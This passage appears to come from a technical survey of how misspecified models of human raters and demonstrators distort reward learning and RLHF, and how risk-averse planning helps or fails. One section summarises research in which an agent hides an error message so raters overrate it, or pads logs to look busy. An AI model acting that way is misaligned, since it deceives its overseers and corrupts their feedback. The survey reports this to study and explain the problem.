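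Under the stronger version, the observer can ignore how the person learns, because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. However, the person's estimates must eventually become correct, so the result does not cover a slot-machine player who gives up on the best machine after some bad luck. The paper also points out that Boltzmann rationality is an unrealistic description of limited rationality, because following it perfectly would require knowing the exact value of every action.

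## Do the same problems arise when people compare outputs instead of demonstrating?

Few people could write an ideal answer to every question that someone might put to a language model, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a number, so that the numbers predict the picks. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. The usual link between the numbers and the picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

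P(rater picks response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options, so the ten choices between a and b could also be ten comparisons of the same two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula.

One advantage of comparisons is that they remove much of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave, but only if the raters follow the model. Under the model, the log-odds of a pick equal β times the difference in reward, so anyone who knows β can work out the difference from a long enough record of choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) explains that if raters see everything and follow the model, their choices reveal the total reward of every possible sequence of events up to one constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

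### Attention that varies from pair to pair

Two responses can split the raters evenly because they are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates them by writing the log-odds for each pair as

log-odds = default + attention × difference in reward

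The reward here is the value a rater would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention is a non-negative number measuring how strongly the difference in reward between responses affects the rater's choice. The default covers anything that favours one response regardless of its quality, such as its position on the screen.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the learner recovers the true reward multiplied by a constant, which is as harmless as a wrong β. Unequal attention is worse because there may be no reward function that fits the picks. Under any reward function, the log-odds around a cycle of comparisons must sum to zero, since (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. Xing proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle and the comparisons link all the responses, some reward function fits them exactly.

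Suppose three answers to a question have true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C use the same method, so raters easily notice the mistake in C when they compare the two. A uses a different method, which raters find hard to compare with B or C. The numbers below follow an example from Xing, and the last column comes from solving the Bradley–Terry equations, assuming each pair is compared equally often.

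| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Picks of the first answer in 100 | Picks under the best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 | 47 |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88 | 75 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 | 73 |

The log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 instead of zero. A reward function that fitted the first two rows would predict 92 picks of A over C, not 60.

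A Bradley–Terry learner still gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11, with C fixed at 0. It therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. When each pair appears equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by total wins. A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons, and B wins 128 because it beats C so heavily. Adding more raters would increase the learner's confidence in the wrong order without correcting it.

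For demonstrations, a β that changed from state to state distorted the inferred strength of preferences but not the inferred best action. That guarantee fails here because the three comparisons overlap, so the learner has to fit three log-odds with only two differences in score. The result also depends on which pairs the developers show. Without the comparison between A and C, the scores would have been 2.4, 2 and 0, which is the right order.

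A more flexible learner can't fix this from the picks alone. Xing shows that any reward function fits the picks if the defaults can take any value. Even without defaults, every reward function that agrees with the majority on each pair fits the picks if the levels of attention are set suitably. The picks therefore don't favour any of these explanations over the others, though a prior can.

Low attention also means that more comparisons are needed. Xing derives a minimum number of picks for telling which of two answers is better, and for small differences this minimum grows with one over the square of attention. Suppose one answer is better by 1, but the learner doesn't know which, and it may be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. It then needs at least 4 picks when attention is 1 and at least 325 when attention is 0.1.

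Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The part of the log-odds that no reward function can represent made up 4.2 percent of their total squared size, compared with about 2.5 percent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is modest, and the evidence for it weakens (p = 0.06) if ties count as half a win for each side. Attention may not be the cause, since pooling votes from different people on different prompts can also create cycles. The Bradley–Terry formula is therefore slightly wrong for these models but still adequate for summarizing their overall rankings.

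Even if the votes had contained no cycles, they might not have reflected quality. If raters add a fixed bonus for a familiar format or a concise answer, the differences in bonus sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, just as differences in real reward do. The learner then fits the votes perfectly and includes the bonus in the reward it infers.

Xing suggests recording how long raters take. In an existing data set, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. The pick alone gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The effect of a given difference on the picks also varied sixfold between people. It is less clear whether timing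 would help with written answers. A rater who overlooks a subtle error may answer quickly, which would make the two responses look further apart in quality than they are.

### Rewards collected or decisions made

When raters compare stretches of behaviour with several steps, the analyst must also decide what they add up. The usual assumption is that they compare the sum of the rewards within each stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Their measure is regret, which for a single stretch is the expected reward lost by departing from the best possible actions. If actions have certain outcomes,

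regret = value of the first state − (sum of rewards + value of the last state)

In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −50 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The summed rewards of the two clips are 0 and −1, so at β = 1 the summed-reward model predicts that 73 percent of raters will prefer the first clip. The regrets are 50 and 0, so the regret model predicts that practically everyone will prefer the second.

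To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gave a penalty of 50, and each move had a small penalty that depended on the road. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average log loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent for the option the person chose. The regret model did better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

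The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. Both models led to near-optimal driving with roughly 180 preferences or more, but with 18 to 91, the regret model did so more often. The summed-reward model had an advantage in this comparison, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of preferences purely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than random movement.

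Part of the problem is that comparisons of equally long stretches cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. Adding 2 per step, for example, raises both sums equally and changes no prediction. But if the true reward is −1 per step, the altered reward is +1 per step, and the best policy is to keep driving and never arrive. The regret model does not have this problem because the change alters which actions are best and therefore which ones cause regret.

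*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, shows that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward, the learner treats the optimal advantage as reward. The optimal advantage is the Q-value of an action minus the value of the best action in that state. In expectation, it equals the true reward plus potential shaping, with the value of each state as h. The ordering of policies is therefore preserved in the environment where people gave their preferences, provided that the learner also gets the constant right. It may not be preserved if the environment changes, because the state values come from the old one. For example, if the learned reward includes the value of being near a bridge, the learner will still send drivers there after the bridge closes.

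The way researchers ask also affects what people compare. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed 39 people the summed reward of each route, 43 people its regret, and 42 others neither. They didn't tell people to use the numbers, but both groups that saw one moved towards the matching model in their preferences (p < 0.01). Teaching people to apply one of the models had the same effect in groups of ten. In another experiment, the researchers taught people in one game and tested them in a second. The training carried over for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out. Changing only the wording of the question also moved preferences towards the intended model in some settings.

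These results suggest that researchers can reduce misspecification by training people to follow the assumed model, which demonstrations rarely allow. This approach has limits, because people who had learned to judge by summed reward followed that model more closely, but the rewards learned from their preferences performed comparatively poorly. The results also imply that a model that describes raters well under one interface may describe them badly under another.

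The distinction between reward and regret has hardly mattered for most language-model training so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that raters usually judge a whole response as one step. If nothing follows the response, its regret is a constant for the prompt minus its reward, and the constant cancels when raters compare two responses to that prompt. The distinction does matter when raters judge part of a longer task, such as an agent's first hour of work on a program that does not run yet.

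### Raters who cannot see everything

An agent's work also tends to include things the rater never sees. Lang and colleagues model a rater who forms a belief about what happened and then chooses Boltzmann-rationally by the total reward they expect under that belief. A standard learner assumes the rater is choosing by the actual total, so even with unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each outcome looks to the rater rather than how good it is.

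In their example, an agent tries to install software, fails, and can hide the error message. Suppose a failed installation causes a loss of 5 whether or not the message is visible. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the agent left the computer alone, which would cause no loss. The rater then expects a loss of 0.5 from the silent attempt and 5 from the one with the message. At β = 1, the rater will prefer the silent attempt 99 percent of the time, although the two are equally bad, and the learner will infer that hiding the message is worth 4.5.

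Lang and colleagues prove that if such training leads to a policy that is not truly optimal, then compared with the optimal policy, it leads raters to overestimate its results more, sacrifices some actual performance to keep them from underestimating its results, or both. An agent that fills the screen with needless logs to show that it has been working is an example of the second fault. The theorem requires that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on chance.

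A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can correct for them. In some cases, the comparisons then determine the total rewards up to a constant, as they do for a rater who sees everything. In others, they leave enough ambiguity to allow an arbitrarily bad policy, because no comparison depends on the reward differences that separate good policies from bad ones.

The learner's own beliefs can be wrong too. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that has to reconstruct the hidden state of the world from a log of observations, using an imperfect model of how the world works. They assume that the raters' picks follow the Bradley–Terry model with the correct beliefs, so their result does not cover the rater in the installation example. Apart from logarithmic factors, and for small errors in belief, their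 bound has the form

error in the reward ≤ K₁ · √(d / N) + K₂ · √(error in the learner's beliefs)

where d is the number of unknown reward parameters and N is the number of comparisons. More comparisons shrink only the first term. This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that the second part of the error must remain, only that the proof cannot rule it out.

The constants can also be huge. Both grow as the Bradley–Terry curve flattens, and strong preferences caused the same weakness in Hong and colleagues' theorem. If the total rewards of two sequences can differ by up to 10, the bound includes a factor of about 22,000. The bound is more useful for showing which errors extra data can reduce than for predicting their size.

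### A few bad labels

Some labels are wrong because raters click the wrong button, misread the task or sabotage it, which has nothing to do with how they think. Several methods protect the reward model against these labels. Like the slips in single choices discussed earlier, they contaminate the data and not the prior over demonstrator models.

The strictest version allows an attacker to inspect the data and arbitrarily alter up to a share ε of the comparisons. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a trimmed likelihood. It fits a reward to the data, keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that this reward explains best, fits again, and repeats until the fit stops improving. If the data cover all the relevant behaviour well, the resulting policy's loss shrinks almost in proportion to ε. Under weaker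 conditions, it shrinks like the square root or the fourth root of ε. The fourth root of 0.01 is 0.32, so one percent of bad labels can still do considerable harm under the weakest conditions. The guarantees assume that the unaltered labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps every comparison but adds a separate correction term to each one's difference in reward. A penalty on the size of these terms keeps most of them at zero. This puts a fixed limit on how much any single label can influence the learned reward, however badly the label disagrees with it. The bound on the squared error contains a term proportional to the share of labels that are bad, so the bound goes to zero only if that share does too.

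They tested the method by training Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on two public sets of human preferences. Another language model then compared the trained models' outputs with those of the model before preference training. DPO won 59.9 percent of these comparisons on dialogue and 57.7 percent on summaries, while the robust version won 64.1 and 62.1 percent.

Even when each label's pull on the model is capped, enough bad labels can add up. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) uses the influence function to show that DPO and four of its variants all have this weakness. The paper proposes a training loss that multiplies each label's pull by the probability the current model gives that label, raised to a positive power. With a power of 1, a label with a probability of 0.01 has about a hundredth of its usual pull,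 and the pull vanishes as the probability goes to zero. The robustness proof assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, that the model can match the correct labels exactly, and that the wrong labels are very unlikely under it.

The methods also estimate how many labels are bad, but these estimates depend on what counts as bad. On a widely used set of dialogue preferences from Anthropic, Bukharin and colleagues' method made corrections for 1.2 percent of the labels. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than 25 percent of those labels are inconsistent.

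### A bias that most raters share

All three methods identify bad labels by their disagreement with the other labels, which works when the other labels are right. Suppose that a short, correct answer is worth 1 more than a long, flawed one, that β is 1, and that a tenth of the raters always pick the longer answer. The correct answer then gets 66 picks in 100, and an ordinary learner infers a difference in value of 0.65. A trimmed likelihood with ε = 0.1 removes ten of the picks for the long answer, since those fit worst. The correct answer now has 66 of 90 picks, and the inferred difference is 1, which is the true value.

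Suppose instead that every rater overvalues the long answer by 2 because it looks thorough. The correct answer then gets only 27 picks in 100, and an ordinary learner infers that it is worth 1 less than the long one. The picks for the correct answer now fit worst, so the method removes ten of them, and the learner infers that the correct answer is worth about 1.5 less. It is actually worth 1 more, so the protection against bad labels has increased the error from 2 to about 2.5. The other two methods also reduce the influence of the minority's labels, so they err in the same direction.

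No adjustment to the method can avoid this while it uses only the labels. If 70 percent of the labels are the reverse of what the true reward would produce, the data look exactly as they would if the reward had the opposite sign and 30 percent of the labels were reversed. Assuming that fewer than half of the labels are wrong rules out the first case, just as assuming that people are not anti-rational did for demonstrations. But this assumption can easily fail on the comparisons that matter most when raters judge by length, format or a confident tone. Xing lists these among the features that take little effort to check, so many raters are likely to rely on them at once.

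A shared bias does less damage if it reverses only a few comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues simulated raters who all gave too much weight to the last part of each clip. When the bias was strongest, a policy trained to make a simulated two-legged robot run earned 69 percent of what training on the true reward achieved, and the robust method raised this to 79 percent. The loss was probably limited because the last part of a clip often agrees with the whole, so most labels were still right and contradicted the wrong ones. If the end of every clip had been misleading, there would have been no correct labels to contradict the wrong ones, and the method could not have helped.

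Developers can do more by changing the comparisons than by reweighting the labels. If they suspect that raters reward length, they can show pairs of equal length, so that any bonus for length cancels. They can also include pairs where experts with plenty of time have established which answer is better, and measure how often ordinary raters disagree. But developers must already suspect the bias to use the first remedy, and must know some right answers to use the second. Pairs of equal length also can't show how much a longer answer is worth to the person who asked.

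## Does a cautious policy protect against a wrong model of the human?

A system that is unsure of the inferred reward can still look for actions that work acceptably under many possible rewards. Maximising expected reward does not do this because, as Ramachandran and Amir proved, it is equivalent to treating the posterior mean as the true reward. A wide posterior and a narrow one with the same mean therefore lead to the same policy. A *risk-averse* policy gives extra weight to the reward functions under which it would do badly. However, it still relies on the posterior, and a wrong model of the demonstrator can leave the true reward with almost no probability.

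### To act or to decline

Suppose a system has watched the ten choices between a and b and can now order a large, non-refundable supply of a for the person. If the person values a more (hypothesis A), ordering gains 1. If the person values b more (hypothesis B), ordering loses 20. Not ordering gives 0 in both cases.

Acting has an expected value of P(A) − 20 · P(B), which is positive when the odds in favour of A exceed 20 to 1. After seven a's and three b's, the odds are e^(4β), so a system that maximises expected value acts if the assumed β is above 0.75.

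A more cautious system can use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over a stated worst fraction of cases, here the worst 5 percent under the posterior. If P(B) is 5 percent or more, the person values b more in all of these cases, and the CVaR of acting is −20. If P(B) is smaller, cases in which acting gains 1 make up the rest of the 5 percent, so

CVaR = [ −20 · P(B) + 1 · (0.05 − P(B)) ] / 0.05 = 1 − 420 · P(B)

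A system that maximises CVaR therefore acts only if P(B) is below 1 in 420, which requires a β above about 1.5. At β = 1, P(B) is 0.018, and acting has an expected result of 0.62 but a CVaR of −6.6. The expected-value system therefore orders the supply, and the CVaR system does not.

### Rewards that a designer wrote down

An early use of this kind of caution dealt with reward functions that people write, not ones inferred from their actions. In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through it.

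Inverse reward design treats the written function, called the proxy, as evidence about what Alice wants:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by following the proxy in the training environment)

This is the Boltzmann model, with writing a reward function as the human's action. Because the training environment contained no lava, Alice was equally likely to write the same proxy reward whether she hates lava or loves it. The posterior therefore remains uncertain about the value of lava, and a robot that plans for the worst of several reward functions drawn from that posterior will go around the lava.

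The researchers tested this on grids of dirt and grass, then added lava to 5 percent of the squares. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one, even when it saw only 50 raw measurements per square and had no label for lava. Both robots did worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

One drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. Another is that the worst case depends on where each reward function has its zero, which behaviour does not reveal. At β = 0.5, for example, the ten choices give a probability of 0.88 that the person values a more. If we set the value of b to 0, a is worth 1 or −1, and a CVaR system chooses b because it carries no risk. If we set the value of a to 0 instead, b is the risky option and the same system chooses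 a. An expected-value system chooses a either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results by assigning zero reward to the average conditions of the training environment, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In the decision about ordering a, declining is a natural zero.

The robot's caution also depends on how good a designer it assumes Alice is. In one approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act as if it had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, so a higher β has the same effect as more demonstrations. They assume a simple model of Alice's errors and leave systematic biases to future work.

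### Balancing the average and the worst cases

Planning for the worst reward function in a sample can be too pessimistic, because one unlikely reward function can decide everything. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise known as BROIL. The system maximises

λ · expected return + (1 − λ) · CVaR of the return

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. At λ = 1 the system ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. For the order of a at β = 1, it acts if λ is above about 0.91.

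They prefer CVaR to the *value at risk*, which is the result at the boundary of the worst 5 percent. The value at risk doesn't reflect how bad the results beyond that boundary are. At β = 1, a loss of 20 has a probability of only 1.8 percent, so the value at risk of ordering a is +1, the same as if the loss were impossible. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also computationally intractable in general.

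CVaR is much easier to optimise because it can be written as a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are all linear. The unknowns are u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. For every state, the sum of u(s, a) over all actions must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected arrivals. The return under any one reward function is the sum, over all states and actions, of u(s, a) times the reward, which is linear in u.

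CVaR can be written in a form that suits this setup:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1 / 0.05) · average of max(0, σ − return) }

Here σ is a trial threshold, and the average is over reward functions drawn from the posterior. For the order of a at β = 1, the best threshold is σ = 1. The return falls short of it by 21 with probability 0.018, so the average shortfall is 0.378, which gives 1 − 20 × 0.378 = −6.6, as before. The linear program adds one variable for σ and one for the shortfall under each sampled reward function. In the solution, the probability of each action in a state is that action's u divided by the total u for the state.

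Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to compute the posterior. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous states and actions and to environments whose workings the system does not know.

Their first experiment modelled a factory whose machines age in four stages. At each stage, the system can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from an assumed distribution of these costs and defined CVaR over the worst 1 percent. At λ = 1 the system never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little expected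 return for a large improvement in CVaR.

In the second experiment, a demonstrator walked to the exit of a small grid of white and red squares whose rewards were unknown, stepping only on white. This suggested that red was worse than white but did not show by how much. The demonstrator also never visited the top right corner, from which the shortest route to the exit crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used the worst 5 percent. From the top right corner, the risk-neutral policy took the shortest route, across red.

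The cautious policy's route at λ = 0 depended on how the researchers defined a bad result. When they measured the return itself, the policy still crossed one red square, because white squares might also carry large penalties and a long detour would then lead to a large loss. The policy avoided red completely when they measured the return relative to the demonstrator's. The demonstrator had never entered a red square, so entering one risked a loss that the demonstrator had avoided.

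BROIL outperformed two earlier methods on both expected return and CVaR. But Brown and colleagues calculated both measures over the same posterior that BROIL had optimised over, rather than using a true reward. The comparison shows that BROIL handles the uncertainty in a posterior well, but it could not have revealed an error in the posterior.

Brown and colleagues assumed β = 10 for the demonstrator, with reward weights scaled to a length of 1. They found very similar results over a range of β, but with a large β the robust policy copied all of the demonstrator's actions, because the posterior no longer allowed for occasional mistakes. They say that BROIL guarantees only robustness to the system's uncertainty about the reward it has learned, not safety.

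### A narrow posterior removes the caution

The order of a shows how quickly a demonstrator model can remove this uncertainty. The ten choices are the same in every row of the table.

| Assumed β | P(B) | Expected result of acting | CVaR of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | −1.5 | −20 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.62 | −6.6 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.000006 | 0.9999 | 0.997 |

At β = 3, the cautious system is almost as confident as the one that ignores risk, even though β = 3 fits the record badly. If the person takes option a out of habit but values option b more, both systems order the supply and the person loses 20.

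This happens because the 5 percent CVaR equals the worst expected result over all distributions that multiply the posterior probability of any reward function by at most 20. At β = 3, CVaR therefore guards against a P(B) of up to 0.00012, but giving people with fixed habits a tenth of the prior can raise P(B) to 0.87. A factor of 20 cannot make up for a demonstrator model that puts P(B) too low by a factor of 100,000. A reward function with a posterior probability of zero has no effect on CVaR.

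A cautious system could also ask for more evidence instead of just declining. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a robot that requests the demonstrations it expects to most reduce the value at risk of its loss. This works if the demonstrator model is right. But suppose the CVaR system with β = 1 declines to order a and watches ten more choices, and the person again chooses a in seven of them. The odds in favour of A are now about 3,000 to 1, and the system orders the supply. If the seven in ten came from habit, the extra choices gave no information about what the person values. A different kind of question, such as what the person would choose if the menu listed b first, might have revealed the habit.

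### Tests with a wrong demonstrator model

The closest published test concerns a risk estimate, not a risk-averse policy. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) presents a method for estimating how much worse a robot's policy might be than the best one. The method draws reward functions from the posterior, computes the policy's loss under each, and reports a high percentile of these losses, with a margin for the limited number of samples.

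The method can be useful when the demonstrator model is adequate. After a single demonstration of safe driving in a simulation, it ranked a safe policy first, one that ignored other cars second, and one that deliberately hit them last. A simpler method, which compared each policy's lane use and collision rate with the demonstrator's, ranked the safe policy last because that policy kept to the right-hand lane while the demonstrator used every lane.

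Brown and Niekum then varied the assumed β on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. The demonstrator took the best action 80 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. For assumed values above 1 and up to 10, the estimated limit on the loss was highly reliable and lower than a limit based on the worst possible reward. At 50, the true loss often exceeded the estimated limit, because the inference treated random actions as evidence about the reward. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 used in earlier studies of expert demonstrators. However, the experiment varied only the assumed amount of noise, and the demonstrator had no systematic bias.

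Research on robots that move around people provides evidence about cautious planning, though it concerns predicting people's movements, not inferring their values. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) simulated a small quadcopter flying past a walking person. The quadcopter modelled the person as Boltzmann-rational and heading for a known goal, and it rejected any path point where the predicted probability of a collision exceeded 1 percent. The researchers kept this limit fixed and compared three settings of β: 0.05, 10, and a value the quadcopter updated continually as it watched the person.

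They replayed 48 walks recorded from 16 people. When people walked straight to the known goal, all three versions were similarly safe and efficient. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, the version that updated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the two fixed versions, which came closer to the person. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three versions kept about the same distance, but the updating version was several seconds faster. So the same 1 percent limit gave different amounts of actual safety depending on which model predicted the collisions.

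*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) reports a similar result for a simulated roundabout. A robot car that relied fully on its model of the other driver collided in 25 percent of cases when that driver was distracted in a way the model did not cover. A version that tracked the model's accuracy detected the problem early and took evasive action, which improved its reward by about 9 percent.

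Updating β works here because the robot soon sees where the person goes. A system that infers values gets no such correction. If someone chooses option a seven times in ten out of habit, the best-fitting β is about 0.85, and the Boltzmann model with this β exactly matches how often they choose a. These choices would not lower the system's confidence in the model, and after observing enough of them, a CVaR system would order the supply.

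No published experiment appears to vary both the noise and the bias of the demonstrator, optimise a risk-averse policy for each resulting posterior, and measure how that policy does under the true reward. Simulated demonstrators like those of Chan and colleagues would make this possible. For now, the case that CVaR fails under a wrong demonstrator model rests mainly on the mathematics and on Brown and Niekum's result about risk estimates.

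### Planning for the worst prior

Γ-minimax, which picks the action that does best under the worst prior in a class, addresses doubt about the model directly. For the order of a, we can use the ε-contamination class. As before, the worst contaminants are the people who value b more and are most likely to have produced the record. If L is the probability of the record for them, and p_A and p_B are its probabilities under hypotheses A and B, acting is worthwhile in the worst case only if

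(1 − ε) · p_A / 2 > 20 · [ (1 − ε) · p_B / 2 + ε · L ]

The left-hand side is the gain from people who value a, and the right-hand side is the loss from those who value b. At β = 1, the expected-value system ordered the supply, but Γ-minimax reverses that decision if more than about 1.5 percent of people may take a with some fixed probability. At β = 3, the threshold is only 0.09 percent, even though P(B) was much lower to begin with.

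Which people the class includes matters even more. The table gives the share of contamination that reverses the decision at β = 1.

| Contaminants allowed | 7 of 10 choices for a | 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational people with any β | 3.4% | 99% |
| People who take a with a fixed probability | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Anyone | 0.003% | practically 0 |

As with the bounds on P(A), a longer record helps against doubt about noise but hardly against doubt about habits. If the class includes habits and ε is above about 2.4 percent, the system would never order a, whatever the record. Some habit always explains the choices at least as well as hypothesis A does, so the right-hand side of the inequality is always larger. The 2.4 percent threshold depends on the potential loss of 20, and would be higher if the loss were smaller.

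How much such caution worsens the outcome depends on what the person is actually like. The next table compares four systems that assume β = 1 and observe ten choices. The column for a correct model gives the average result when half of the people value a more and half value b more. The last two columns are for people who value b more but take a out of habit.

| System | Orders a after | Model correct | Habit, takes a 70% of the time | Habit, takes a 90% of the time |
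|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 7 or more a's | 0.31 | −13.0 | −19.7 |
| 5% CVaR | 9 or 10 a's | 0.10 | −3.0 | −14.7 |
| Γ-minimax, ε = 1.2% | 7 or 8 a's | 0.21 | −10.0 | −5.0 |
| Γ-minimax, ε = 2.5% | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model is correct, the CVaR system gives up about two thirds of the available benefit. In return, it often avoids harm from a weak habit, because few people with a weak habit choose *a* nine times in ten. But it offers little protection from a strong habit, which produces the records that the system treats as the strongest evidence.

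Γ-minimax with ε = 1.2 percent does the opposite. It orders a after seven or eight a's but declines after nine or ten, even though nine or ten a's are stronger evidence for A under the Boltzmann model. Someone with β = 1 would be expected to choose b now and then, so a nearly unbroken run of a's looks more like habit. The rule still does badly with weak habits, because it guards against a small share of habitual people in the prior, while the columns on the right assume that everyone is habitual. The only system that is safe in both cases is useless because it never acts.

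A less drastic alternative is to give habitual people a specific probability in the prior and then use expected value or CVaR. Suppose the analyst assumes β = 3 but gives 1 percent of the prior to people with habits, spread evenly over all fixed probabilities of choosing a, with half valuing a more and half valuing b more. After the ten choices, P(B) is 0.08 instead of 0.000006, and both systems decline. CVaR can therefore protect against a bias that the analyst has included in the model, even at a low prior probability. Γ-minimax is useful when the analyst can describe a bias but can't say how common it is or which option it favors.

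### Worst-case choice over sets of models

No experiments seem to have tested Γ-minimax in reward inference, but recent work has tested a related rule in a simpler setting. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a decision theory for agents that cannot represent the world exactly. The agent assigns probabilities where it has grounds for them, and otherwise keeps a set of possible models without weighting them. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

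*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) develops a theory of learning for repeated choices of this kind. Each option has a fixed set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set every time the agent chooses the option. The agent doesn't know the sets in advance. For certain families of these problems, Kosoy proved limits on how far the agent's total reward falls short of the best total it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets.

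Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent. It observes its own rewards directly, so the experiments do not concern inferring anyone's values. In one experiment, the agent's only information was that the first option gave a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second did so with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. It always chose the second option, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have kept choosing that option even if the first had given more reward for a long time, because an adversary could be luring it into switching. The researchers point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice.

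In another experiment, one option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the 0.7 option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky and instead planned for the worse case. But it did assign ordinary probabilities to which option was more likely to give the reward, so it could still learn that.

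The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that started with a definite probability that the world was risky. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that knew this did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. Both suffered a catastrophe in 4 percent of runs and had a median regret of 9.6, which corresponds to choosing the trapped option once. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with knowing which world it is. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1 percent of worlds were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs and had a median regret of about 610.

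When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. In a safe world, each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent chose it about 99 times. The same needless inaction occurs when a system has enough doubt about habits that it never acts.

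The Bayesian agent that did so badly had the trap among its hypotheses but gave it too little probability. The researchers had also put the trap in the infra-Bayesian agent's set. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case choice can make up for a badly wrong probability, but it did not test a danger missing from both agents' hypotheses. In reward inference, a bias that the demonstrator model leaves out altogether is such a danger, and planning for the worst model in a set helps only if someone has thought to include a model with that bias.
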